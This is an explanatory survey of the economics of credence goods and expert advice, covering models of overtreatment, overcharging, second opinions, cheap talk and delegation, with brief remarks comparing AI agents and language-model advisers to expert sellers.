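# Credence goods and expert advisers who shape their clients' decisions

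## What credence goods are and how experts can mistreat clients

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell whether it was the one they needed, often even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples, and economists also include legal advice, financial advice and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city. In each case, an expert knows more about the client's problem than the client does. The expert diagnoses the problem and recommends or supplies a response, and the client relies on that judgement and usually pays for it. If the expert also earns money by fixing the problem, the client has reason to worry about the diagnosis.

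### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson began classifying goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying for it, for example by trying on a coat. The buyer has to use an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, to judge it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, whose quality a buyer cannot be sure of even after using it. Their typical example is a car repair.

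Better wine gives more pleasure, and the drinker notices. But any car repair that is big enough gets the car back on the road, and the owner gains nothing from a bigger one, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. The owner therefore learns very little from a needless repair, whereas a drinker learns from a bad bottle what to avoid next time. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a garage that changes brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would have if the old ones had been faulty.

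Some economists use "credence good" for organic food, or for tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. A shopper for these goods knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it, and a label backed by honest inspections would solve that problem. The client of a doctor or mechanic has a harder problem, because she does not know what to ask for. Dulleck and colleagues use the term only for this second kind of case, which is the one that matters for expert advice.

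### Arrow on doctors, Darby and Karni on fraud

Economists described the problem before they had a name for it. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, traced nearly all the ways medicine differs from other trades to uncertainty. Recovery from a disease is as hard to predict as the disease itself, and most people fall severely ill too rarely to learn from experience. Buyers of most goods know less than producers about how the goods are made, but understand well enough what the goods will do for them. A patient, however, knows far less than the doctor about what a treatment will do. This gap makes the doctor's knowledge hard to buy, because a patient who knew enough to value the information would already have it.

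Patients therefore have to trust their doctors, and society expects more of a doctor than of a salesman. It expects a doctor's advice about further treatment, in particular, to be free of self-interest. Arrow saw professional ethics and licensing as institutions that develop where the market leaves a gap, and he pointed to the rarity of profit-making hospitals, which had about 3 per cent of American hospital beds in 1958. He thought these arrangements worked imperfectly and had drawbacks. Licensing maintains a minimum quality, but it also restricts the supply of doctors and raises the cost of care. He added in a footnote that doctors may once have known little more than their patients, but that both sides' belief in the difference shapes the market.

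Darby and Karni studied experts who seek profit and compete for customers. Karni's later account, in Chiu and Karni (2020), *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, rests on two conditions: the expert knows more than the client, and diagnosis and repair cost less together than apart. A mechanic who has drained the cooling system and removed half the parts to find a leak has already done some of the repair, so an owner who goes elsewhere for a second opinion pays for that work twice. The client can judge afterwards whether the service solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. Darby and Karni concluded from this that competing sellers will persistently prescribe more than clients need.

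The form of the fraud depends on how busy the seller is. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, interpret Darby and Karni's 1973 article as arguing that sellers with idle capacity do unnecessary work, while sellers with more customers than they can serve charge for work they have not done. Darby and Karni also wrote of a "client relationship", the habit of going back to the same provider. Karni (2022), in *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets*, builds a model of dentists and garages around this habit. A provider whom a client catches through a second opinion loses that client's future business, so Karni finds that loyalty reduces fraud somewhat but does not eliminate it.

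The 1973 argument was informal, as Chiu and Karni note, and economists still disagree about how widely it applies. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formal model, prices alone keep experts honest if a short list of conditions holds. In Chiu and Karni's model, which includes queues and customers who differ in how costly they find a second opinion, some fraud always remains.

### Three ways to mistreat a client

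Suppose a car is leaking coolant. Either a gasket, which is a cheap seal, has failed, or the cooler has cracked and needs replacing. The owner sees only the leak, while the mechanic can look inside and find the cause. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a repair of this kind to distinguish three forms of mistreatment. In this example, with invented figures, a new gasket costs the garage €50 in parts and labour, and the garage charges €80 for it. A new cooler costs the garage €400, and it charges €500.

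Undertreatment means supplying a service too small to solve the client's problem. For example, a car's cooler has cracked, but the mechanic only fits a gasket. The car may run for a few days before it leaks again. The repair uses €50 of parts and labour and benefits almost nobody.

Overtreatment is the opposite, a larger and more expensive service than the problem needs. In this case, only the gasket has failed, but the mechanic replaces the whole cooler. The owner leaves satisfied, though she has paid €420 more than she had to. The garage gains only €70 of that, because its margin rises from €30 to €100. The other €350 pays for parts and labour the car did not need. A new cooler may last longer than the old one would have, so the extra work may have some value. It counts as overtreatment when the extra benefit is smaller than the extra cost.

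Overcharging means billing for more than the garage supplied. Suppose the gasket has failed and the mechanic replaces it but bills for a new cooler. The owner is again €420 poorer, but this time the garage is €420 richer, because it used no more material or labour than the repair needed. The overcharge itself only transfers money. Waste comes later, when owners who expect padded bills put off repairs, pay for several opinions or avoid garages altogether, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain. Faults that a €50 gasket would have fixed then go unrepaired.

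On these figures, a dishonest garage would rather overcharge, which brings it an extra €420, than overtreat, which brings only €70. If it can lie on the bill, it has no reason to do needless work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that, in general, overtreatment becomes a problem only where overcharging is impossible. A rule that forces garages to bill honestly can therefore replace overcharging, which transfers money, with overtreatment, which wastes resources, even if owners lose no more than before.

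The frauds can also occur together. A mechanic might find a cracked cooler, fit only a gasket, and bill the client €500 for a cooler. The mechanic has then undertreated the client, whose car still leaks, and overcharged them.

### What the client cannot see

The owner may not know what the car needed, what the mechanic did, or whether the repair worked. In the simplest case she can at least see whether it worked, and the outcomes are as follows.

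| | The gasket had failed | The cooler had cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic fits a gasket | Car works | Car leaks again |
| Mechanic fits a new cooler | Car works | Car works |

The car works in three of the four cases. A dry floor is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because the owner would also see one after an unnecessary new cooler. She learns both what she needed and what she got only if the leak comes back.

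Verifiability means that the client can check which service the expert supplied, though not whether she needed it. In the strict sense that Dulleck and Kerschbamer use, she must also be able to prove which service she received, so that the garage cannot charge for a cooler after fitting a gasket. Their article opens by advising car owners to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. If the old cooler is there, the owner knows that the garage did not bill her for a replacement it never made. Most owners cannot tell whether the old cooler had cracked, but those who can recognise a sound one are also protected against overtreatment. Restorers of historic cars similarly photograph each step of their work. In many repair trades, the chamber of commerce publishes standard times for common jobs, which customers can compare with the hours on the bill.

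Liability means that the expert must solve the client's problem. A liable mechanic cannot fit only a gasket to a car with a cracked cooler and keep the money. Warranties create this duty in the repair trades. In Karni's model of dentistry, the threat of a malpractice suit creates it, and the penalty is large enough to deter any dentist from treating too little. Liability does not prevent overtreatment or overcharging, since a mechanic who replaces every cooler, cracked or not, still meets the duty.

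Liability also depends on somebody being able to tell that the service failed, which is often hard outside car repair. In another of Emons's examples, a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Failure is even harder to identify in the treatment of severe illness because, as Arrow pointed out, good treatment can fail and patients can recover after poor treatment. With preventive work, a client who pays to avoid a problem and never has it cannot know whether it would have occurred without the service.

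Under either rule, the client still does not learn what she needed. She would have to make the diagnosis herself to know that, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem.

### Sellers, advisers and agents

The mechanic diagnoses the fault, recommends a repair and carries it out. An adviser is an expert who recommends a service but does not supply it. A surgeon who recommends an operation and then performs it is like the mechanic, while a doctor whose prescription goes to an independent pharmacy is an adviser on the drug. Many countries keep doctors and pharmacies separate so that doctors do not profit from selling the medicines they prescribe.

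A financial adviser typically recommends a fund or an insurance policy that another company provides, much as a doctor prescribes drugs that an independent pharmacy sells. But if the provider pays the adviser a commission on each sale, the adviser has much the same interest as a seller. The harm also differs slightly, because coolers and gaskets can be ranked from large to small, while two funds may simply suit different people. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that in such cases economists speak only of "mistreatment", a service that does not fit the client.

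Government also belongs here, though it fits less neatly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer mention two theoretical papers that treat politicians as the experts and voters as their clients, one on public infrastructure and one on how much the state needs to spend. Inside a ministry, the politician is the client. An official studies the problem and writes an options paper, and the minister chooses from it, often with no way to tell whether a better option was left out. No one pays the official a commission, but he or she can still care which option the minister chooses. If the official's own department then carries out the policy, the official's position is again close to that of the mechanic, who both diagnoses the fault and repairs it.

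In the theory of delegation, the client is called the principal and the expert is called the agent. The principal hands over a task or a decision, and the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot observe. An AI agent, a software system that carries out tasks on its own, is in the same position as the mechanic when it finds a fault in a company's program, recommends a fix and then makes the change. The person who gave it the task often cannot tell whether a smaller change would have been enough, or even exactly what the system did.

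Because a client's need is hard to observe, what researchers can learn about mistreatment depends on their method. In laboratory markets, they assign the need themselves and can add or remove liability or verifiability, but the setting is artificial. In other studies, undercover clients take a car or teeth in known condition to working professionals, which detects real mistreatment but lets researchers vary only a few things at a time. Administrative records cover many more decisions but seldom show what each client needed, so economists look at whether the services provided vary with the fees. Accounts from inside government describe how officials choose and word the options, but nobody can rerun the decision with a different briefing paper. Experimenters can rerun an AI system as often as they like under different instructions, although a result for one model may not hold for the next.

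## Theory of experts who sell what they recommend

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model, prices can keep experts honest because experts post them in advance and clients draw the right conclusions from them. Earlier theories had predicted different amounts and kinds of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduced most of these results by removing the conditions for honesty one at a time.

### The model and its conditions

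In the model, a client has either a big problem or a small one. She knows how likely each is but not which one she has. An expert can find out by examining her. As with the gasket and the cooler, a small treatment costs the expert less but solves only the small problem, while a big treatment solves either. The client values a solution equally in both cases and gets nothing from a treatment that fails.

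Experts first post a price for each treatment. The client sees the prices and chooses an expert or stays away. The expert then diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment, supplies one and charges for one. Because the prices come first, the client can work out from them what the expert will later want to do.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts will give every client the right treatment, at no extra cost to anyone, under three conditions. First, clients must all have the same chance of a big problem and place the same value on a solution. Second, a client must accept the recommendation once she has heard it, much like a car owner whose gearbox has already been taken apart. Third, the market must have at least one of verifiability, which rules out overcharging, and liability, which rules out undertreatment.

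The proof also relies on two less obvious assumptions. The first is that clients know what each treatment costs the expert, an assumption Dulleck and Kerschbamer call very strong. The second is that an expert who earns the same from either treatment chooses the right one. Slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would be enough to make the expert do so.

### A worked example

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) assigns values to the model's parameters. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client, and big and small problems are equally likely. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and the small one 2. A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6, her outside option, while an expert without clients earns nothing. Four experts compete for four clients. Diagnosis is free and always correct, and prices are whole numbers.

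Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so it creates a gain of 6 per client. Four clients and four experts can therefore earn at most 24 between them.

With no rules, an expert earns most by supplying the small treatment and charging the price of the big one. Clients foresee this. The small treatment solves half of their problems, so it is worth 5 to them on average. At a price of 4, they would stay away because they would keep only 1. At a price of 2, the expert would only cover the cost. The price is therefore 3, and every client with a big problem pays it without having the problem solved. Clients keep 2 on average, experts earn 1 per client, and total income is 12.

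Even this poor market exists only if a solution is worth enough to clients. If a solution were worth 9 instead of 10, a client who paid 3 would keep 1.5 on average, less than the 1.6 she gets by staying at home.

Under verifiability, the expert has to charge for the treatment actually supplied, and so prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup. If that is the big treatment, every client gets it. The lowest price that leaves the expert a profit is then 7, and the client keeps 3. If it is the small treatment, every client gets it at a price of 3 and keeps 2 on average. An expert who charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one earns 1 from either, and so has no reason to lie. This expert's clients always have their problem solved, and on average they pay 5 and keep 5. All clients prefer this offer, so every expert has to match it, and total income reaches 24.

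Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still bill for either treatment. So the expert supplies the cheapest treatment that works and charges everyone the price of the big treatment. Clients expect this and compare experts only on that price, which competition brings down to 5. At that price, an expert loses 1 on a big problem and gains 3 on a small one, for an average gain of 1. Clients keep 5, and total income is again 24. The experts overcharge every client who has a small problem, but clients do as well on average as they would under verifiability, because competition lowers the price to account for the overcharging.

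Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the outcome under liability as a single price for both treatments, so the expert need not lie on the bill. They compare it to American health maintenance organisations, which care for their members at a fixed price per person. Patients often complain that these organisations undertreat them. One reason may be that liability is weak in medicine and some of the organisations have obtained legal relief from it.

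In theory, repeating the game for 16 rounds makes no difference if experts are selfish and everyone knows when the game ends. In the last round, an expert has no reputation left to protect and will cheat if the rules allow it. Clients expect this however well the expert behaved before, so the expert gains nothing by being honest in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. These predictions assume selfish and fully rational players, and both human players and language models depart from them in experiments.

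### Why equal markups remove the motive to misdiagnose

Suppose the client can verify the treatment and an expert in the example keeps the price of the small treatment at 3, a markup of 1. The table shows what happens as the expert changes the price of the big treatment.

| Price of big treatment | Markup on big treatment | What the expert supplies | Client keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Always the small treatment | 2 |
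| 7 | 1 | The treatment the client needs | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | Always the big treatment | 2 |

The client gains when the price of the big treatment rises from 6 to 7, because at 6 the expert does not supply it even when she needs it. At 8, the expert supplies it whether she needs it or not. The expert's diagnosis is useful to her only when both treatments carry the same markup, as they do at 7.

An expert with no rivals would also choose equal markups, at prices of 6 and 10, and so would still be honest. Clients would pay 8 on average and keep 2, a little more than their outside option, and the expert would earn 4 from each. An expert who can take nearly all the gain from a treatment wants that gain to be as large as possible, and honest treatment makes it largest.

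Dulleck and Kerschbamer see nearly equal markups in garages that charge one hourly rate for all their work, and in insurance brokers and travel agents whose margins hardly differ between products. Where verifiability and liability both hold, overtreatment is the only remaining danger, and preventing it doesn't require exactly equal markups. The markup on the big treatment just has to be no larger than the markup on the small one. Taxi fares roughly follow this pattern. The meter records the route and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can cheat only by taking a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride discourages detours by making many short trips more attractive than a few long ones.

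Clients see prices, but the expert's incentive depends on markups. In Hilger's (2016) model, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, some experts can supply the small treatment more cheaply and others the big one, and clients cannot tell them apart. Honest experts of the two kinds would have to post different prices. But then one kind could copy the other's prices, look honest, and earn more from one treatment than from the other. Hilger finds that this prevents full honesty. Knowing the expert's costs may be the condition that ordinary clients are least likely to meet.

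### Clients who can refuse

The single expert in the example charges 10 for the big treatment, the full value of a solution. A client who could still walk away with her 1.6 after the diagnosis would refuse this price. The expert would have to cut the price of the big treatment to 8 to keep her, and the price of the small one to 4 to remain honest. The profit per client would fall from 4 to 2. Selling everyone the big treatment at 8 would earn the same, so honesty would no longer be more profitable than overtreatment.

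Fong and co-authors (2014), in another model that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, show when dishonesty is the most profitable strategy for an expert in such a market. In their model, solving one problem can create a larger gain than solving the other. If solving the big problem creates the larger gain and big problems are common enough, the expert profits most by overtreating everyone who has a small one. If solving the small problem creates the larger gain and small problems are common enough, the expert profits most by undertreating everyone who has a big one.

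Liability also depends on the expert committing to treat every client after the diagnosis. At the uniform price of 5, the expert loses money on every big problem and would otherwise turn away clients who have one.

### Second opinions

A client who can refuse can also go to another expert. She doesn't need to if she can verify the treatment and experts compete, because prices are already close to cost and diagnoses are honest. Under liability alone, the uniform price makes clients with small problems pay 5 for a treatment that costs 2, which subsidises clients with big problems. The uniform price does not last when clients can get second opinions.

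Suppose that one expert in the example offers only the small treatment, at a price of 3. A client who goes there first has an even chance of saving 2 and an even chance of having to pay for a second visit elsewhere, so going there first is worthwhile if a visit costs her less than 2. The other experts soon see only big problems, on which they lose money at 5, so they raise their price to 7. Clients now pay 3 or 7 for treatment, still 5 on average, but half of them also pay for a second visit they did not need before.

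Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that clients' search for opinions can divide a market among specialists, and gave the example of backyard garages that do minor repairs alongside certified dealers that do everything. Everybody in such a market is honest. Liability prevents the cheap expert from selling the small treatment to a client with a big problem, and the cheap expert charges so much for the big treatment that nobody would accept it, so exaggerating a client's problem would only lose the client. The credence problem leads to duplicated diagnoses instead of fraud. Wolinsky found that search is more likely to discipline experts where visits and diagnoses are cheap, and reputation where they are expensive. If experts sometimes make mistakes in diagnosis, search by some clients also tends to raise prices for others.

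Specialists can enter only if experts are free to set their prices. Where a law or a professional body fixes prices, and treating a big problem is more profitable than treating a small one, overcharging returns. Experts then sometimes exaggerate the problem, and clients sometimes refuse the treatment. An expert who truthfully reports a small problem is certain of a modest profit, while one who exaggerates either earns a larger profit or loses the client. Sülzle and Wambach (2005) found that such a market can have three outcomes. Fraud can settle at a low or a high level, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report, or every expert can lie and no client seeks a second opinion, because the other experts would lie too.

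Experts may mislead clients because a second opinion is available. In a model by Alger and Salanié (2006), experts recommend the big treatment to everyone so that clients with small problems don't find out and go to a cheaper expert. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that the effect of second opinions on fraud is ambiguous, which seems right for the theory. The effect depends largely on whether prices can change and on what the client learns from the first visit.

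### Clients who differ

A single expert who serves different kinds of client may give honest advice only to some of them. In a variant of the earlier example, half the clients have a 25 per cent chance of a big problem and the other half have a 75 per cent chance. The expert cannot tell which group a client belongs to. Clients can verify the treatment, and prices no longer have to be whole numbers.

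An expert who serves everyone honestly can charge at most 5.4 for the small treatment and 9.4 for the big one, earning 3.4 from each client. Higher prices would drive away the high-risk clients, who usually end up paying for the big treatment. The expert can earn more by making two offers. The first is an honest diagnosis, with prices of 7.4 and 11.4. The second is the big treatment at 8.4 for anyone who asks, without a proper diagnosis. Low-risk clients accept the first offer and high-risk clients the second. The expert earns 5.4 from a low-risk client and 2.4 from a high-risk one, or 3.9 on average.

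High-risk clients therefore get the big treatment even in the quarter of cases where the small one would do. The expert could serve them honestly at a lower price, but then the low-risk clients would take that offer too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive this pattern for the general case and give the example of computer warehouses that sell a few models cheaply while specialist dealers sell the full range with advice. If clients differ in how much they value a solution rather than in their risk, the less profitable clients get too little treatment. Both distortions disappear when experts compete and none has market power.

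### Diagnosis that takes effort

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert can diagnose the client's problem without effort. Equal markups remove the expert's motive to lie about the diagnosis. But if diagnosis takes work that the client cannot observe, an expert who earns the same from either treatment also has no financial reason to do that work.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, isolate this problem. In their model, a client could need any of a very large number of services, all with the same cost and price, so experts have no reason to lie but may guess to save effort. A client can detect guessing by collecting opinions until two match, since two guesses practically never would. But if every expert worked hard, no client would pay for a second opinion, and if no client sought one, no expert would work hard. At best, therefore, some experts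 make an effort some of the time. Price competition discourages that effort, and Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that price controls would raise welfare, whereas in the basic model freely chosen prices keep experts honest.

Penalising experts for failed treatments can cause overtreatment. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, summarise a model in which the diagnosis may be wrong and the expert compensates the client if the small treatment fails. In their experiment, the small treatment costs the expert 20 and sells for 60, and the big one costs 60 and sells for 100, so both have a markup of 40. The expert pays 50 in compensation. The diagnosis is right 70 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of clients have a big problem.

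If the diagnosis indicates a small problem, there is still a 22 per cent chance that the problem is big. The small treatment then earns the expert about 29 after expected compensation, while the big one earns a safe 40, so a selfish expert gives everybody the big treatment. Cutting the price of the big treatment to 80 solves this by reducing what it earns to 20. The expert then chooses the small treatment when the diagnosis indicates a small problem, and the big treatment when it indicates a big one, because the small treatment would earn only about 10 in that case. With uncertain diagnosis, honest service requires a lower markup on the big treatment than on the small one, and the right difference depends on how accurate the diagnosis is.

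### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Darby and Karni suggested in 1973 that one person should make the diagnosis and another supply the treatment, as doctors and pharmacies do. This separation removes the motive for a false diagnosis, unless the two collude. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis implies that separation suits prescription drugs better than surgery or car repair, where it would duplicate much of the work.

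Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain a further advantage of separating diagnosis from treatment, which Bester and Dahm (2018) found. In Bester and Dahm's model, the diagnosis takes hidden effort, and only the client knows whether the small treatment worked. If it fails, she has to wait for the big one. A payment that depends on her report would give the expert a reason to diagnose carefully, but it would also give the client a reason to lie about the result to pay less. With two experts, her total payment can stay the same whatever she reports. If she reports a failure, the diagnostician receives less and the treatment provider receives more. The client therefore gains nothing by lying, and the diagnostician still loses money when the diagnosis is wrong.

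### Experts of differing skill

*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) studies a market with one expert. The expert is either highly skilled and always diagnoses correctly, or less skilled and sometimes errs in either direction. Clients can verify which treatment they received, but the expert is not liable for failures.

If an expert's diagnoses are unreliable enough, the best service is to ignore them. In the worked example, giving everyone the big treatment creates a gain of 4 per client. Following a diagnosis that is right with probability q creates a gain of 1 + 5q, which exceeds 4 only if q is above 0.6. A mechanic who is right 55 per cent of the time should therefore fit the big part every time, though this would look like systematic overtreatment to an outsider. Liu and colleagues show that experts at either level of skill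 will choose the best service if clients can see how skilled they are.

If clients cannot see how skilled an expert is, a less skilled expert can copy the prices of a highly skilled one, and the market may settle in a wasteful state. For instance, both kinds of expert may post prices that lead them to give every client the big treatment. A highly skilled expert who switched to honest prices might lose clients, because they could take the unfamiliar prices as a sign of low skill. While this lasts, neither raising the share of highly skilled experts nor slightly improving the skills of the others makes any difference, because no expert uses the diagnosis. Less skilled experts can also cause the opposite waste by charging equal markups and following diagnoses they should ignore.

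In this model, a good outcome always exists if an expert who earns the same from both treatments picks the better one for the client, but the market may not reach it. Liu and colleagues conclude that certificates of skill can help and never do harm. A large enough improvement in the weaker experts' diagnoses, perhaps from better training or AI tools, would guarantee a good outcome.

### How honest experts can increase fraud

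Ting Liu's *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011) found that a market can get worse as more of its experts care about their clients. In Liu's model, a conscientious expert wants both to earn money and to repair the client's problem. Experts are liable for what they treat, but they can turn clients away, and the client cannot verify the treatment.

In an invented example, repairing a small problem costs 1 and is worth 4 to the client, while repairing a big one costs 7 and is worth 8. The two problems are equally likely, so a repair is worth 6 on average, which is less than the 7 a big repair costs.

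If all experts are selfish, they charge 4 for a small repair and 8 for a big one, and they are honest. Clients always accept the small repair but accept the big one only three times in seven. An expert who exaggerated a small problem would therefore earn 7 three times in seven, or 3 on average, which is no better than the certain 3 from telling the truth. The refusals that keep experts honest also leave 57 per cent of big problems unrepaired.

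If a third of the experts are conscientious, they can offer to repair anything for 5 because they are willing to lose 2 on a big problem. Selfish experts post the same price, and clients cannot tell the two apart. The selfish experts repair only small problems, charging 5 for a repair worth 4, and turn away clients with big ones. Clients still accept because the good deal from a conscientious expert makes up for the bad deal from a selfish one. Since two thirds of the experts are selfish, 67 per cent of big problems go unrepaired, more than when nobody was conscientious.

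In an earlier version of the paper, from 2006, Liu finds that selfish experts stay honest when conscientious ones are rare but cheat when conscientious ones are common. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer object that Liu uses "overcharging" in an unusual sense, to mean charging more than the repair is worth to the client. Their objection is about terminology, though, and the extra problems left unrepaired are still a real loss.

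Fong and co-authors reach a similar result for a market with verifiability and no liability. In their model, honest experts always recommend the right treatment, regardless of profit. The presence of these experts makes clients more willing to accept an expensive recommendation, so a dishonest expert can charge more for one. An expert who was already honest gains nothing from this extra trust, so dishonesty becomes the more profitable choice in a wider range of markets.

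In both models, selfish experts profit from trust that honest ones have earned. Colombo and Ursino (2020), in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns*, find that clients generally do best when their belief about the share of honest experts differs from the true share. In their market, where clients can get second opinions and experts can overtreat, the belief that serves clients best is also more optimistic than the one that would make experts most honest.

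### How a better-informed client can suffer more fraud

Knowing more about their own problem can also hurt clients. In Hyndman and Ozerturk's (2011) model, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, some clients get a rough indication of how serious their problem is before they visit the expert, who can see what they have learned. The expert is liable and the client cannot verify the treatment, so the danger is overcharging. Clients who place a low value on fixing a big problem are never overcharged. Among the others, the expert most often overcharges those whose information suggests a big problem.

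A client with such information finds an expensive diagnosis easier to believe, so the expert can exaggerate to her more often before she begins to refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client will accept the expensive repair only if she thinks there is at least a two in three chance that she needs it. If she starts from even odds, the expert can exaggerate half of all small problems before her confidence falls below that level. If her information has raised the chance of a big problem to 60 per cent, the expert can exaggerate three quarters of small problems. If it has lowered the chance to 40 per cent, the expert can exaggerate only a third.

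Information thus helps clients who get good news and harms those who get bad news, even when the news is accurate. De Jaegher (2012) finds that hiding the information from the expert does not fully protect them. In his model, clients can verify which treatment they receive, so the expert defrauds them by overtreating and has a strong incentive to do so. Clients with good news always reject a recommendation for the expensive treatment. The expert therefore adjusts the fraud to clients with bad news, who pay for unnecessary treatment more often when their information is more reliable.

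## Theory of advisers who only recommend or choose the options

An adviser with no treatment to sell may still want a different decision from the one that suits the client, because of a commission or a personal preference. Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the client cannot check it.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount, in millions of euros, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her official knows the right amount, but she does not. Her loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and the right amount. The official's loss is measured in the same way, except that he always wants her to spend 0.1 more than the right amount.

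If the minister believed exact figures, the official would add 0.1 to each. The minister would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the official would add 0.2, and so on. The minister therefore cannot rely on any exact figure.

She can rely on a vaguer statement. Suppose the official says only whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. If she believes him, she does best to spend the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the official wants her to spend 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he does not mind which she chooses. He prefers 0.15 when the right amount is smaller and 0.65 when it is larger, so he has no reason to lie.

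No other dividing line works. If the line were at 0.5, for example, the minister would spend 0.25 on hearing "below" and 0.75 on hearing "above". An official who knew that the right amount was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would falsely say "above".

A third message would not be credible either. The official is indifferent at each dividing line only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times his bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, but the whole scale has a length of 1. An official with a bias of 0.01 could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, while one with a bias of 0.25 or more could convey nothing. Because the ranges get longer, the official's advice is more precise when he recommends spending little, against his own inclination.

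Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this form under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. The client can also always ignore the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

People in experiments share more information than the theory predicts, as Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) note in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found that language models share almost all of theirs. Models in the adviser's role mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a client who knows the bias can subtract it to get the true value.

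### Listening or handing over the decision

Without advice, the minister would spend 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. With the official's advice, she loses 0.031. If she let him decide, he would always spend 0.1 too much and she would lose 0.1 squared, or only 0.01. Delegation uses everything he knows but adds a small, constant error, whereas from his advice she learns only that the right amount lies within a wide range. He prefers delegation too, because he gets exactly what he wants.

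Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, shows that delegating the decision to the adviser is better in this model than asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. The table follows from his formulas.

| Official's bias | Credible messages | Minister's loss if she listens | Minister's loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
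| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

If the official sends the same message whatever he knows, the minister learns nothing from it. At a bias of 0.27, he can tell her nothing credible, but she still does better by letting him decide than by deciding herself. Above a bias of about 0.29, she does better deciding alone.

The minister cannot get the same result by promising to follow the official's advice, because he knows that once she heard an exact figure, she would want to subtract 0.1. Delegation works because it prevents her from changing his choice. She does slightly better if she delegates but limits what he can choose. Ottaviani credits the economist Bengt Holmström with finding that the best limit in this example is a cap of 0.9, which reduces her loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087.

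Dessein extended the comparison beyond this example in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that the client does better to delegate the decision than to listen to advice when the conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In some cases, she does best to give the decision to an intermediary. If the official's bias were 0.24, the minister would lose 0.078 by listening to him and 0.058 by letting him decide. She would lose 0.050 by giving the decision to a colleague with a bias of 0.12, who would then listen to the official. The official can tell the colleague more than he can tell the minister because he disagrees less with the colleague.

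Delegation loses its advantage if the client can control what the adviser learns, according to *Informational control and organizational design*. Suppose the official has a bias of 0.1 again, but learns only which quarter of the range contains the right amount. He will report the quarter honestly, because the smallest possible lie would raise spending by 0.25, leaving it on average 0.15 above what he wants, while honesty leaves it only 0.1 below. The minister then loses 0.005, half of what she would lose by delegating.

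In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he studies what matters to him. If he has to persuade a client who discounts advice based on that information, he may instead study what is equally useful to both of them, and in those cases the client does better by listening to his advice than by delegating the decision to him.

For a yes-or-no decision, it may not matter which the client does. In the model of *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed client gets the same result either way. The adviser recommends some bad projects, but enough good ones to make his advice worth following. Repeated dealings help the client more. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an adviser and a client who meet many times reach a compromise that gives the client most of the gain from honest advice.

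### Formal and real authority

A client who keeps the right to decide may leave the decision to the adviser in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out what the available projects are worth, and each may fail. At least one project would do serious harm, so a principal who has learned nothing will not pick one herself. She approves whatever the agent proposes, because the project he prefers benefits her on average.

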